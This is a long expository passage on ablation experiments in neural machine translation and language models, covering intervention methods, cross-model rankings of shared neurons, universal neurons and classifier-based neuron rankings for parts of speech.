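# Are groups of neurons causally necessary in neural machine translation? Ablation experiments and the evidence for modules

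## Translation networks, neurons and what ablation can show

Neural machine translation is translation by a neural network that has learned the task from examples. The first successful systems, built around 2014, were recurrent networks. Researchers moved to the Transformer design after 2017 and now also study general-purpose large language models, which translate on request. All of these networks turn each word into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and transform it step by step until they produce a word of the translation. In most of this research, a neuron is one number in such a vector.

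The activity of some neurons varies with properties that a linguist would recognise. One neuron's activity climbs steadily from the start of a sentence to its end, another's is high for past-tense verbs and low for everything else, and another is active only when the output is French. Observing this activity cannot establish whether the network needs its tense neuron to get tense right, or whether the network consists of modules, meaning groups of neurons that work together on one function and are largely separate from the rest. Researchers therefore use ablation, in which they remove the contribution of chosen neurons and measure what the model can no longer do. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare the method with lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers infer the function of a brain area from what an animal or patient loses when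 that area is damaged.

### From a sentence to its translation

An encoder-decoder network has two halves. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and the decoder produces the translation from those vectors, one word at a time. (Real systems work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words.)

In the recurrent form each half is usually an LSTM, short for long short-term memory. An LSTM works through a sequence word by word and carries a state forward as it goes. The state consists of a cell vector c, which serves as the longer-lasting store, and a hidden vector h, which the rest of the network receives. At word t the LSTM computes

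cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

where each multiplication runs number by number. The vector g holds candidate new content. The vectors f, i and o are gates: their entries lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them afresh at every word from that word and the previous hidden vector. Where f is near 1 and i near 0, the cell keeps its old value. A single number can in this way carry the information that the subject was plural across a long clause until the verb arrives.

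The earliest decoders received only the encoder's final state, which had to represent the entire sentence. Attention removed this limit. At each output word, the decoder compares its own state with the encoder's hidden vector for every source word, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the encoder's vectors. When the next French word is *chat*, most of the weight will normally fall on *cat*. The decoder uses this average and its own state to compute a score for every word in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

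The Transformer drops the word-by-word state and relies on attention throughout. Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward layer. The heads determine which other words each word draws information from. The feed-forward layer processes each word's vector separately. It expands the vector, often to four times its length, applies a nonlinear activation function, and compresses the result back. Heads and feed-forward layers add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so each word has a running total called the residual stream. Millière and Buckner describe it as a kind of memory that later layers can read from and write to. In a Transformer built for translation, the decoder also has attention heads that draw on the encoder's output.

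Most large language models have only a decoder. To translate, the model receives a single text, such as an instruction to translate into German followed by an English sentence, and continues it token by token with the translation. No part of the model is dedicated to processing the source sentence, and the model also uses the same neurons for arithmetic, program code and conversation. An ablation that impairs translation may therefore impair many other abilities too.

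### What counts as a neuron, and what counts as a loss

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, define a neuron as the output of a single dimension of any network component, so the term covers several kinds of object. In an LSTM, a neuron is normally one entry of the hidden vector. In a Transformer, it may be one entry of a layer's output (768 per layer in the base version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model), one entry of an attention head's output (64 in the same model), or a feed-forward neuron, which is one unit in the expanded middle of the feed-forward layer, after the activation function. Many recent models use a gated feed-forward layer, where a neuron's value is the product of two branches, only one of which has passed through the activation function. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, counts 147,456 neurons of this kind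 in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for program code, with 6,144 in each of its 24 layers.

The choice affects what an ablation removes. An entry of a layer's output is a running total that every earlier head and feed-forward layer may have added to, so setting it to 0 removes all of those contributions, whereas setting a feed-forward neuron to 0 removes only what that one unit adds. Wilam also points out that neurons differ in their ordinary values. One may be near 0 and another near 3, and one may vary by tenths while another varies by tens.

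The standard measure of lost function in translation research is BLEU, which scores the overlap between a machine translation and a human reference from 0 to 100. The score is the geometric mean of the proportions of the machine's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty if the output is too short. Suppose a ten-word translation matches the reference except for the fifth word, a verb in the wrong tense. The proportions are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and the score falls from 100 to about 66. A harmless synonym in the same place would lower the score by the same amount. A drop in BLEU can show that an ablation did damage, but researchers have to count tense errors separately to find out whether it damaged tense.

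### Correlated, necessary, part of a module

It takes separate evidence to show that a neuron's activity correlates with tense, that the model depends on the neuron to translate tense correctly, and that the neuron belongs to a tense module.

Correlation is the easiest to establish. A researcher can plot a neuron's values over many sentences, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as tense from the network's vectors. Millière and Buckner illustrate the weakness of this evidence with a pond. If someone throws block letters into the water, a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond uses the word.

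Testing the second claim requires an intervention. A group of neurons is necessary for a function if the function fails without the group, and sufficient if the function survives without the other neurons under test. Neither property implies the other. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examined neurons that help to distinguish human writing from machine writing. Inserting values from other texts into the selected neurons flipped the verdict on human texts 10 to 16 times as often as doing the same to random neurons. Yet replacing the selected neurons' values with their averages lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six text generators, much the same as for random neurons. Only Cohere's generator showed a clear loss, of about 1 point. The selected neurons could evidently change the verdict, but they were mostly not necessary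 for accurate detection.

Random groups matter so much because the removal of any large set of neurons does some harm. If 500 neurons that respond to verbs cost a translator 10 BLEU points, the figure means little until it stands beside the cost of 500 neurons chosen by lot. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, put the comparison into a formula:

necessity = (accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the chosen group) / accuracy of the intact model

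The random group must have the same size and types of component as the chosen one, and must not overlap with it. If accuracy is 80% with the model intact, 70% after the random ablation and 30% after the targeted one, necessity is 0.5. But one random group is not enough. Wilam removed the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to a given element of the Python language and compared the effect with that of 200 random sets of the same size. A few random sets did far more damage than the typical one. At the end of the model's main training, the targeted sets did more damage than the average random set for 14 of 16 language elements.

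Removing a group of neurons can damage tense more than removing a random group does, but the group may be necessary for everything. It must therefore also be selective, meaning that its removal harms one function much more than others. Comparing functions can mislead, though, because some are more fragile and will suffer most from almost any ablation. Li and Subramani avoid this problem by holding the function fixed and changing the group. They ablate a task's own group, then the groups belonging to five other tasks, and compare the losses on the first task. When the groups consisted of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, ablating a task's own group did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than ablating the others under one method of selecting groups, and 5.4 under another. With groups of feed-forward neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. In these five language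 models, the large components were thus necessary for most of the tasks but not selective, while the groups of neurons were selective. The tasks did not include translation.

### Ways of intervening

Zeroing sets the activations of the chosen neurons to 0 each time the network computes them, then lets the computation continue. It needs no data or preparation, and *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) describes it as the most common form of ablation. Its drawback is that 0 is not always a neutral value, and it is an extreme one for a neuron whose activation is usually around 3.

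In mean replacement, the researcher records a neuron's average value over a body of text, then fixes the neuron at that average for every word. Its value stays at the usual level but no longer varies with the input. Other variants use the neuron's value from an unrelated input or its most common value.

The choice of replacement value can change the result. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than mean replacement in image-recognition networks. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) could not reproduce this in general, because the outcome depended on the activation function, the regularisation during training and the order in which neurons were ablated. The clearest explanation seems to be in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li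 and Janson, 2024). A replacement value can do harm by deleting information that later layers use, or by inserting false information, as when it makes the network process one input as though it were another. Li and Janson call the second effect spoofing and treat only the first as a measure of importance, so they search for the constant that does the least damage. For the typical attention head or feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, this constant did 11.1% of the damage from zeroing and 33.0% of the damage from mean replacement, which means that most of the damage measured by the usual methods came from spoofing.

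Shifting changes a neuron's value instead of removing its contribution. The researcher records the neuron's average value for past-tense verbs and for present-tense verbs, then moves its value from one average toward the other and checks whether the tense of the translation changes. A change shows that the neuron can control tense, but not that it is necessary for producing the right tense. Experiments on tense, number and gender have compared shifting with ablation on the same neurons.

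A property may also be spread over many neurons as a direction, that is, a weighted combination of them. Projecting out that direction starts with a linear probe for the property, whose weights w (scaled to length 1) define it. The researcher then subtracts from each vector x its component along w:

x′ = x − (w · x) w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the product w · x is 2, and subtracting 2w from x gives (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons have changed and neither is 0, but the probe's output is now 0. A new probe can often still detect the property, so researchers repeat the procedure until no new probe does better than chance. Millière and Buckner explain that if the model then performs worse, one can infer that it was using the information. The procedure doesn't remove information that a linear probe cannot detect.

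Pruning with retraining permanently deletes neurons, heads or connections, continues training on the original data, and then measures translation quality. If quality recovers, this shows that the remaining parts can learn to compensate, but the deleted parts may still have been necessary before retraining.

### An example with three neurons

Suppose a small decoder puts a verb in the past tense whenever a score exceeds 0.5. Neurons A and B each stand at 0.6 for a past-tense verb and at 0 for a present-tense one. Neuron C is always near 5, whatever the sentence, and the next layer has learned to subtract 5:

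score = A + B + C − 5

All the other scores, for number, gender and word choice, use the same C and the same subtraction. Half of the verbs in the data are in the past tense, so A and B each average 0.3.

| Intervention | Score, past verb | Score, present verb | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0 | Both correct |
| Zero A (or B) | 0.6 | 0 | Both correct |
| Zero A and B | 0 | 0 | Past tense disappears |
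| Zero C | −3.8 | −5 | Past tense disappears, and all other scores collapse too |
| Replace C by its mean | 1.2 | 0 | Both correct |
| Replace A and B by their means | 0.6 | 0.6 | Present verbs come out in the past |
| Shift A to 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Present verbs come out in the past |

A and B are redundant: they hold the same information, so removing one changes nothing. An experimenter who removes neurons one at a time will correctly find that neither is necessary for tense on its own, but will miss that the pair matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats this as an OR gate, in which either input is enough. Breaking one input of an OR gate has no effect, but restoring one input in a broken network does. With an AND gate, which needs both inputs, breaking one has an effect and restoring one does not. The OR gate also explains why shifting A alone works in the table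 when zeroing A alone does not.

A real example comes from English text prediction. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used a clustering algorithm to find six feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, one in each of six layers, that favour words beginning with a vowel after the article *an*. Setting all six to 0 changed the model's preferred continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from *essential* to *crucial*. Over prompts ending in *an*, the median KL divergence, which measures how much the next-word probabilities changed (0 means no change), was 4.99. Setting six random neurons to 0 instead left the divergence near 0 for most prompts.

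In a further test on 100 prompts, Shilov and colleagues switched off nearly all other feed-forward neurons in those layers and then removed members of the group in every combination. The average divergence was 0.06 with the whole group intact and stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when any one member was removed. Removing a particular pair raised it to 0.65, removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

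So groups of neurons need to be tested as groups, but there are too many to test them all. A layer of 500 neurons contains 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million triples, and Sajjad and colleagues note that testing all combinations is NP-hard in general, so an exhaustive search is impractical. Researchers use shortcuts instead. Most commonly, they rank neurons by supposed importance, then check the ranking by ablating from the top and then from the bottom. If the ranking is good, ablating the top neurons should do more damage.

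Neuron C can mislead in the opposite way. Zeroing it destroys the past tense, so a researcher who measured only tense would call it a tense neuron, even though it carries no information about tense or anything else. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found a few values of this sort, which are extremely large, vary very little for their size, and act as constant biases that later computation depends on. Replacing a value with its mean helps identify such constants. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reasons that if a model does about as well with the average as with the actual value, the value was probably a constant. Comparison with random groups offers less protection against this mistake. If neurons like C are rare, random groups will seldom contain one, so ablating neurons chosen by a ranking that happens to favour large values will do much more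 damage than ablating random groups, even if the ranking has not located any function.

Mean replacement can also hide damage, as the sixth row of the table shows. The averages of 0.3 in A and B add up to 0.6, which is above the threshold, so every verb comes out in the past tense. An experimenter who tested only past-tense sentences would see no damage. If a third of the verbs had been in the past tense instead of half, the averages would have been 0.2 and every verb would have come out in the present.

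### What makes a group a module

A group of neurons that is necessary and selective need not be a module, and researchers disagree on what would make it one. One approach groups neurons with similar activity, assuming that neurons that respond to the same inputs do the same job. Another uses the weights to find groups with dense connections inside and sparse connections to the outside. A module can also be defined by its function, as a part that affects one aspect of the output and can be removed without much harm to the others. Ablation tests this functional definition most directly.

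These definitions may group neurons differently. Two neurons might respond to questions in nearly the same way but have very different effects, with one promoting the question mark and the other moving the verb to the front. Conversely, a neuron that responds to *yesterday* and one that responds to the ending *-ed* may both push the translation toward the past tense, though they are rarely active on the same word.

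In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) measured how much different ways of grouping neurons disagree. They trained 249 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and computed the similarity of every pair of neurons within a layer in eight ways. Four "upstream" measures compared how neurons respond to inputs, and four "downstream" measures compared how neurons affect the output. For each measure, an algorithm divided the layer into groups to maximise a modularity score, which is the similarity within groups minus what would be expected by chance. The upstream measures mostly produced similar groups, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream ones. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures also appeared in untrained networks. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons,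 raised the modularity score most, apparently by making neurons near-copies of each other. A high modularity score in these networks could therefore reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour.

Lange and colleagues studied tiny networks on a simple task and offer their clusters only as a working definition, but their result is still a reason for caution about larger networks. They also cite earlier work in which even extremely sparse connections between groups did not always keep the groups' functions separate, so dense wiring inside a group does not guarantee a separate function either.

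Ablation is harder to use as evidence for modules if the important components change from one sentence to the next, since one would expect a module for a function to be the same group each time. Li and Subramani checked this by selecting the most important components separately for each example of a task and measuring how much of each selection recurred in at least half of the examples. Under one selection method, the median was 88.6% for attention heads and whole feed-forward layers and 3.9% for feed-forward neurons. Ablation showed that the recurring neurons were selective, but they made up only a small fraction of what the model appeared to use on any one example.

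## Erasing the neurons that independently trained translators share

The decoder ends a translation by producing a special end-of-sentence token, and recurrent systems usually produced it at a sensible point although nobody had programmed a rule for length. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) attributed this ability to a group of units in the LSTM's state. They recorded the units' values while the network processed a sentence and produced its translation, and found some whose values change steadily from word to word, like counters. This evidence is only correlational, because they did not set the units to 0 and check whether the translations then ran too long or ended early.

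Later work on a language model did intervene. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a separate small network on each of the 5,120 numbers in the output of the second attention layer of Llama-2-13B-Chat, to find which ones predict the length of the text the model will generate. They then multiplied the length-related numbers by a scaling factor, and the output length changed as they raised the factor. Like shifting, this is evidence that the numbers can control length, but not that they are necessary for controlling it.

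Both studies began with a property and looked for neurons that follow it. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019) instead looked for important neurons without choosing a property in advance. They assumed that networks trained separately on similar tasks learn similar things, so the most important neurons should appear in some form in every network.

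### Four rankings

Bau and colleagues trained 18 LSTM encoder-decoder models with attention on United Nations documents. Fifteen translate from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models per language. The other three only copy English sentences. The three models for each language learned from different parts of the data, each with 500,000 sentences. A neuron here is one of the 500 entries of the hidden vector in the encoder's top layer. Because every model takes English input, researchers can run all 18 on the same text and compare their neurons word by word.

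Let xᵢᵐ be the values that neuron i of model m takes over all the words of a text, and let ρ be the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the averages and scales of the two neurons. The first ranking, MaxCorr, scores a neuron by its best match in any other model:

MaxCorr(xᵢᵐ) = max over m′ ≠ m and j of |ρ(xᵢᵐ, xⱼᵐ′)|

Every neuron has 8,500 possible partners, 500 in each of the 17 other models. The formula takes the absolute value of the correlation because a neuron whose activation falls wherever its partner's rises carries the same information, and the next layer can reverse the sign with a negative weight.

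MinCorr also finds the best match in each of the other models, but then keeps the worst of these:

MinCorr(xᵢᵐ) = min over m′ ≠ m of ( max over j of |ρ(xᵢᵐ, xⱼᵐ′)| )

Suppose neuron A's best matches in three other models have correlations of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, while neuron B's are all 0.6. MaxCorr ranks A first (0.9 against 0.6), but MinCorr ranks B first (0.6 against 0.2). A high MaxCorr score can come from a chance match with one other model, whereas a high MinCorr score requires a fairly good match in all of them.

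Both scores compare neurons one to one, so they can miss information that another model spreads over several neurons. If a neuron in one model equals the sum of two independent neurons with equal variance in another, its correlation with each is only about 0.71, even though the two together determine it completely. The third ranking, LinReg, accounts for this by predicting each neuron with a linear regression on all 500 neurons of another model and ranking first the neurons with the smallest mean squared error. Unlike a correlation, this error depends on scale, so unless the neurons are on a common scale, a neuron that hardly varies will get a small error because there is little variation to predict.

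SVCCA, the fourth method, compares combinations of neurons in both models rather than single neurons. It first reduces each model's vectors to their main directions of variation, keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis then finds the weighted combinations of these directions, one from each model, that correlate best, then the next best pair, and so on. This ranks directions that may each involve all 500 neurons. Two models that hold identical information in differently mixed neurons would get perfect scores from SVCCA and mediocre ones from MaxCorr.

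### Erasing from the top and from the bottom

To test a ranking, Bau and colleagues let the encoder process the whole sentence normally, set the chosen neurons to 0 in the hidden vector of every source word, and then ran the decoder on the altered vectors. The encoder's own computation therefore stays intact, and the experiment tests only whether the decoder depends on what those neurons deliver. For SVCCA, where a direction has no single neuron to set to 0, they used a projection:

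E′ = E C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

E has one row of 500 numbers per word, and the columns of C are the directions left after deleting the first or last k. The formula keeps only the part of each word's vector that is a combination of those remaining directions.

In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 neurons (10%) ranked by MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. With SVCCA, erasing only the top 5 directions lowered BLEU by 15 points, and erasing 50 left poor translations. Erasing from the top also hurt translation more than erasing from the bottom in the other language pairs.

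Erasing 5 directions did about as much damage as erasing 50 neurons. A single direction can capture one kind of information spread across the whole vector, whereas a single neuron holds only its own share. So the information these translators share does not correspond neatly to individual neurons, which is some evidence against the view that each neuron in the encoder has one job.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, applied a similar method to larger vectors. They trained translators from English to French, French to English and German to English, again with three models per pair, each trained on a separate third of the data. The models had two-layer encoders that process the sentence both forwards and backwards. Like MaxCorr, their method scored a neuron by its best correlation with any neuron in the other models, but their formula has no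 absolute value, so strong negative correlations don't count. Zeroing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. The same pattern appeared in LSTM language models, where they measured the damage by how much worse the models predicted the next word.

To test whether one model is enough to find these neurons, Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons of a single model by variance and by distance from the mean. Fewer than 10% of the top 50 neurons in these rankings were also in the top 50 of the cross-model ranking, and erasing the top neurons from the single-model rankings did less damage. This result also weakens the objection that the cross-model ranking merely favours neurons with large or widely varying values. Zeroing such neurons can do damage for uninteresting reasons, as with the constant neuron C in the earlier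 example. A few of the top neurons in the cross-model ranking could still supply a constant that the decoder relies on, and neither group tried mean replacement.

Versions of a model saved earlier in its training run can substitute for separately trained models and require less compute. Bau and colleagues ranked the final model's neurons by MaxCorr against these earlier versions. For English–Spanish, this ranking and the one from separately trained models shared 34 of their top 50 neurons and 8 of their top 10. For English–Arabic, they shared 33 and 7. Two random sets of 50 neurons from 500 would share about 5. So the neurons that have a counterpart in other networks are largely the ones that had developed their role some time before training ended.

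### Position, word identity and parentheses

What do these neurons encode? Bau and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's variance disappears once the word's position in the sentence is known, and how much disappears once the word itself is known:

explained share = 1 − (average variance among words with the same position) / (total variance)

with "the same identity" in place of "the same position" for the second measure. In the English–Spanish model, neuron 464 has a position share of 92% and a word share of 10%, so its value depends almost entirely on how far into the sentence the word stands. Neuron 260 is the reverse, at 0.71% and 94%. It follows the identity of the word and singles out words such as *and*, *or* and *well*. The two shares can add up to more than 100%, as with neuron 124 (77% and 48%), because some words tend to occur in particular places.

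If a neuron or direction counts as tracking position when the position share exceeds half, and as tracking word identity when the word share does, the top ten of the four rankings look quite different:

| Ranking | Damage from erasing the top | Position | Word identity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | 15–20 points for 50 neurons | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| MinCorr | 15–20 points for 50 neurons | 8 | 2 | 0 |
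| LinReg | 15–20 points for 50 neurons | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 15 points for 5 directions | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Position dominates the MinCorr ranking even further down. Bau and colleagues label 13 of its top 20 neurons as position neurons. This is probably because MinCorr requires a match in every model, and position is one of the few things useful to both a copying network and translators into five languages. They suggest that position is also simple enough for a few neurons to encode, whereas information about a word is richer and spreads over many. That would explain why LinReg and SVCCA, the two methods that combine neurons, pick out word identity. The top SVCCA directions include one for position, one for *the* and one for conjunctions.

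Of the four neurons in MaxCorr's top ten that fit neither description, neuron 49 becomes active for several words after *and* or *or*, and neurons 394, 221 and 90 mark the boundaries or interiors of noun phrases. Further down the list, neuron 269 is positive for English nouns whose Spanish translations are feminine and negative for those whose translations are masculine. A researcher who had searched only for properties of English would have missed this, because English nouns have no grammatical gender.

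In most of the models there was also a neuron for parentheses. To find it, Bau and colleagues fitted one bell curve to a neuron's values inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets and another to its values outside, then used the two curves to guess where each word stood. They scored the guesses by F1, which combines the share of correct detections with the share of cases found and runs from 0 to 1. These are five of the fifteen translators:

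| Model | Best neuron | F1 | F1 of second-best neuron | MaxCorr rank of best neuron (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian, no. 2 | 23 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 11 |
| English–Spanish, no. 1 | 232 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 15 |
| English–Chinese, no. 1 | 49 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 6 |
| English–Arabic, no. 1 | 212 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 85 |
| English–French, no. 3 | 205 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 228 |

The Russian model has one clear parenthesis neuron. In the Chinese model at least two neurons hold the information, and in the third French model no neuron tracks parentheses well. In 12 of the fifteen translators, the best parenthesis neuron was among the top 50 in the MaxCorr ranking. In the weak cases, which neuron comes out best also depends on the measurement. In the first version of the paper, Bau and colleagues named different neurons as the best ones for the first Arabic model (383 instead of 212) and the third French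 one (253 instead of 205). Whether a translator has a parenthesis neuron therefore varies between training runs, even with the same architecture and language pair.

### What the lost BLEU points stand for

The erasure experiments establish that the decoder depends more on neurons with counterparts in other models than on neurons without them. This result concerns translation as a whole, because Bau and colleagues measured every loss in BLEU, which does not separate one kind of error from another. They did not erase the Russian model's parenthesis neuron and count the unclosed brackets, or erase the position neurons and check what kind of errors followed. In the terms of the previous section, they tested whether the top group was necessary for good translation, but not whether any neuron in it was selective.

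A position neuron could be necessary for many functions without belonging to a module for any of them. Position helps guide the decoder's attention, since the next word to translate often stands just after the last one. If the decoder cannot tell early words from late ones, its attention may land in the wrong place, and vocabulary, agreement, tense and brackets would all suffer. This account is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

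Erasing a neuron by setting it to 0 can also mislead the decoder. Dalvi and colleagues show a position neuron (number 1903 in their numbering) that is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, passes through 0 in the middle and is strongly positive at the end. Setting it to 0 for every word gives the decoder the false information that every word is in the middle, an effect that Li and Janson call spoofing. Replacing it with its mean would not help much, because the mean is presumably near 0 too. Some unknown part of the 15 to 20 point drop may therefore reflect how badly the decoder handles contradictory information, rather than how much it needs to know the position.

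Even so, the damage can't come only from losing position information. MinCorr's list is full of position neurons and LinReg's top ten has only three, yet erasing 50 neurons did about as much damage under both rankings. Unless the two lists converge further down, other neurons must account for much of the damage under LinReg, and neurons that track word identity are the natural candidates.

The control group is also a weakness, because both teams compared the top of a ranking with its bottom, which by construction contains the neurons least like any in other networks. Erasing 50 random neurons would presumably lower the score by between 2 and 20 points. A drop of 4 points would mean that the shared neurons are exceptional, whereas a drop of 12 would mean that most of the encoder is important and the bottom 50 are unusually dispensable. The experiments show that the ranking puts neurons in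 a sensible order, but not how much more the top neurons matter than a typical group.

Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons using grammatical labels. Erasing the top neurons in those rankings hurt translation less than erasing the neurons shared across models, but more than erasing the bottom of the cross-model ranking. So the neurons that track grammar are not simply the same ones that translation as a whole depends on.

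Whether models share a neuron depends partly on the task. Bau and colleagues took a neuron that tracks verb tense in an English–Arabic model and looked for its closest counterparts in other models. The correlations were 0.66 and 0.57 in the other two English–Arabic models. They were weaker in the three English–Chinese models (0.51, 0.30 and 0.18, ignoring sign), since Chinese rarely marks tense, and weaker still in the three copying models (0.33, 0.19 and 0.03). All these models process the same English verbs, so the input alone cannot explain the counterparts. Translation models seem to develop them because translation requires choosing a tense in the target language, which copying does not.

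### Shared neurons in Transformers

Researchers have since looked for shared neurons in Transformers, though in models that predict English text rather than translate. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies each of the small and medium versions of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Other researchers had retrained these copies from different random starting points. The study correlated the activations of feed-forward neurons over 100 million tokens.

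With so many candidates, any neuron will find a partner that resembles it to some degree. Gurnee and colleagues corrected for this with a baseline that the translation studies lacked. They multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which mixes all the neurons of the layer into new, arbitrary combinations, and looked for the best match among those as well. The excess correlation of a neuron is the difference, averaged over the other four models:

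excess(i) = average over m of ( max over j of ρ(i, j) − max over r of ρ(i, r) )

where j runs over the real neurons of model m and r over the random combinations. A neuron whose best match has a correlation of 0.7, but which also finds a random combination at 0.3, has an excess of 0.4. They called a neuron universal if its excess exceeded 0.5, a threshold that they admit has no principled basis.

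In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The choice between MaxCorr and MinCorr would hardly have mattered, because a neuron's highest correlation in the most similar model was on average only 0.049 above its highest correlation in the least similar one. Such a small gap is plausible for networks that differ only in their random starting point, but the translators of Bau and colleagues also differed in training data and target language.

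The universal neurons respond to features familiar from the LSTMs. The most common type, found mostly in the first two layers, becomes active for one particular word or word fragment. Others respond to the token's position in the text, the previous token, plurals and verb forms, or topics such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is a neuron that responds more strongly to tokens beginning with that letter. Many universal neurons have near-duplicates, including 105 for the marker at the beginning of a text. Gurnee and colleagues found very few literal copies among the weights, and think it more likely that the near-duplicates average out each other's errors or differ in the rarer things they respond to. Either way, ablating one member would probably understate the importance of the set, and they point out that redundant paths complicate ablation studies. They take the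 low percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

Bau and Dalvi did not remove the universal neurons as a group, but Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) did in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, which studied five GPT-2 small models saved at three points in training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point remained so at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At the last point, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6. Zeroing the universal neurons substantially changed the model's next-word probabilities and worsened its predictions, while zeroing the others changed little. This agrees, at least in direction, with what Bau and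 Dalvi found for translators.

However, the comparison is hard to interpret because Nandan and colleagues describe the second group at one point as control neurons and at another as all the non-universal neurons. If they zeroed all of them, about 94% of the feed-forward neurons together contribute almost nothing, which would be a remarkable finding that they do not discuss. If they zeroed a sample of equal size, the result is much less surprising. Removing universal neurons from the first layer also did far more harm than removing them from any later layer. Gurnee and colleagues found most of the neurons for single words in the first layers, and they describe these neurons as an extension of the model's vocabulary table. A model that has lost part of its record of which word it is processing will do worse at everything, so a large loss there does not point to a particular function, and neither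 did the fall in BLEU. The experiment that would bear on modules is removing whole families of universal neurons, which Nandan and colleagues name as future work.

Whether networks share neurons also affects how far an ablation result from a single network generalises. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares attention heads across retrained copies of the same model, and warns against treating a circuit, meaning a set of components that together carry out a task, as a definitive account if it comes from one training run. For example, someone who studied the parenthesis neurons in only the second English–Russian model would have reported a sharply localised function, while someone who studied only the third English–French model would have reported none.

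## Neurons for parts of speech and word meaning

The cross-model ranking finds neurons that a translation model depends on, but it does not identify what they do. Dalvi and colleagues also used Linguistic Correlation Analysis, in which they started from a linguistic property and looked for the neurons that encode it. A neuron is again one of the 2,000 numbers in the hidden vectors of their two-layer encoders. They recorded these numbers for every word of 20,000 source sentences and used automatic taggers to label each word with its part of speech or a finer morphological tag, such as "verb, future, third person singular". For English they also used sentences with semantic tags, which sort words by meaning into classes such as months, locations and relations. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the 2,000 numbers and used its weights to measure each neuron's importance.

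### From classifier weights to a ranking

The classifier is a logistic regression with one weight for every combination of neuron and label. For a word with the vector z, the probability of label l is

P(l | z) = exp(θₗ · z) / Σₖ exp(θₖ · z)

where θₗ holds the 2,000 weights for label l and k runs over all labels. A large positive weight in the list for *verb* means that high values of that neuron make the label *verb* more likely, and a large negative weight means the opposite. Training searches for the weights that minimise

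L(θ) = − Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | zᵢ) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term shrinks as the classifier gives the correct labels higher probabilities. The other two terms penalize large weights, and this combination of penalties is called elastic net.

The two penalties have different effects on redundant neurons. Suppose neuron A signals verbs, neuron B gives the same signal at 90% of the strength, and the classifier needs a total signal of 1. The absolute-value penalty (λ₁) is 1 for A alone, 1.11 for B alone, and in between for any mixture, so it is lowest when A has a weight of 1 and B has a weight of 0. The squared penalty (λ₂) is also 1 for A alone, but weights of 0.55 for A and 0.50 for B produce the same signal with a penalty of only 0.55. This is because squaring penalises one large weight more than two medium ones. So λ₁ favours single neurons and λ₂ keeps correlated neurons together. Both neurons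 need to be near the top of the ranking for ablation, because a translator that loses only A still has a nearly complete copy of the signal in B.

Dalvi and colleagues tried nine values of each penalty on English parts of speech and chose 0.00001 for both, which lowered accuracy only from 94.0% to 93.4%. With λ₂ at 0, accuracy fell to 82.8% when λ₁ was 0.001 and to 47.7% when it was 0.01. It stayed at 14.3% for λ₁ values of 0.1 and above, presumably because every weight had become 0 and the classifier gave every word the same tag.

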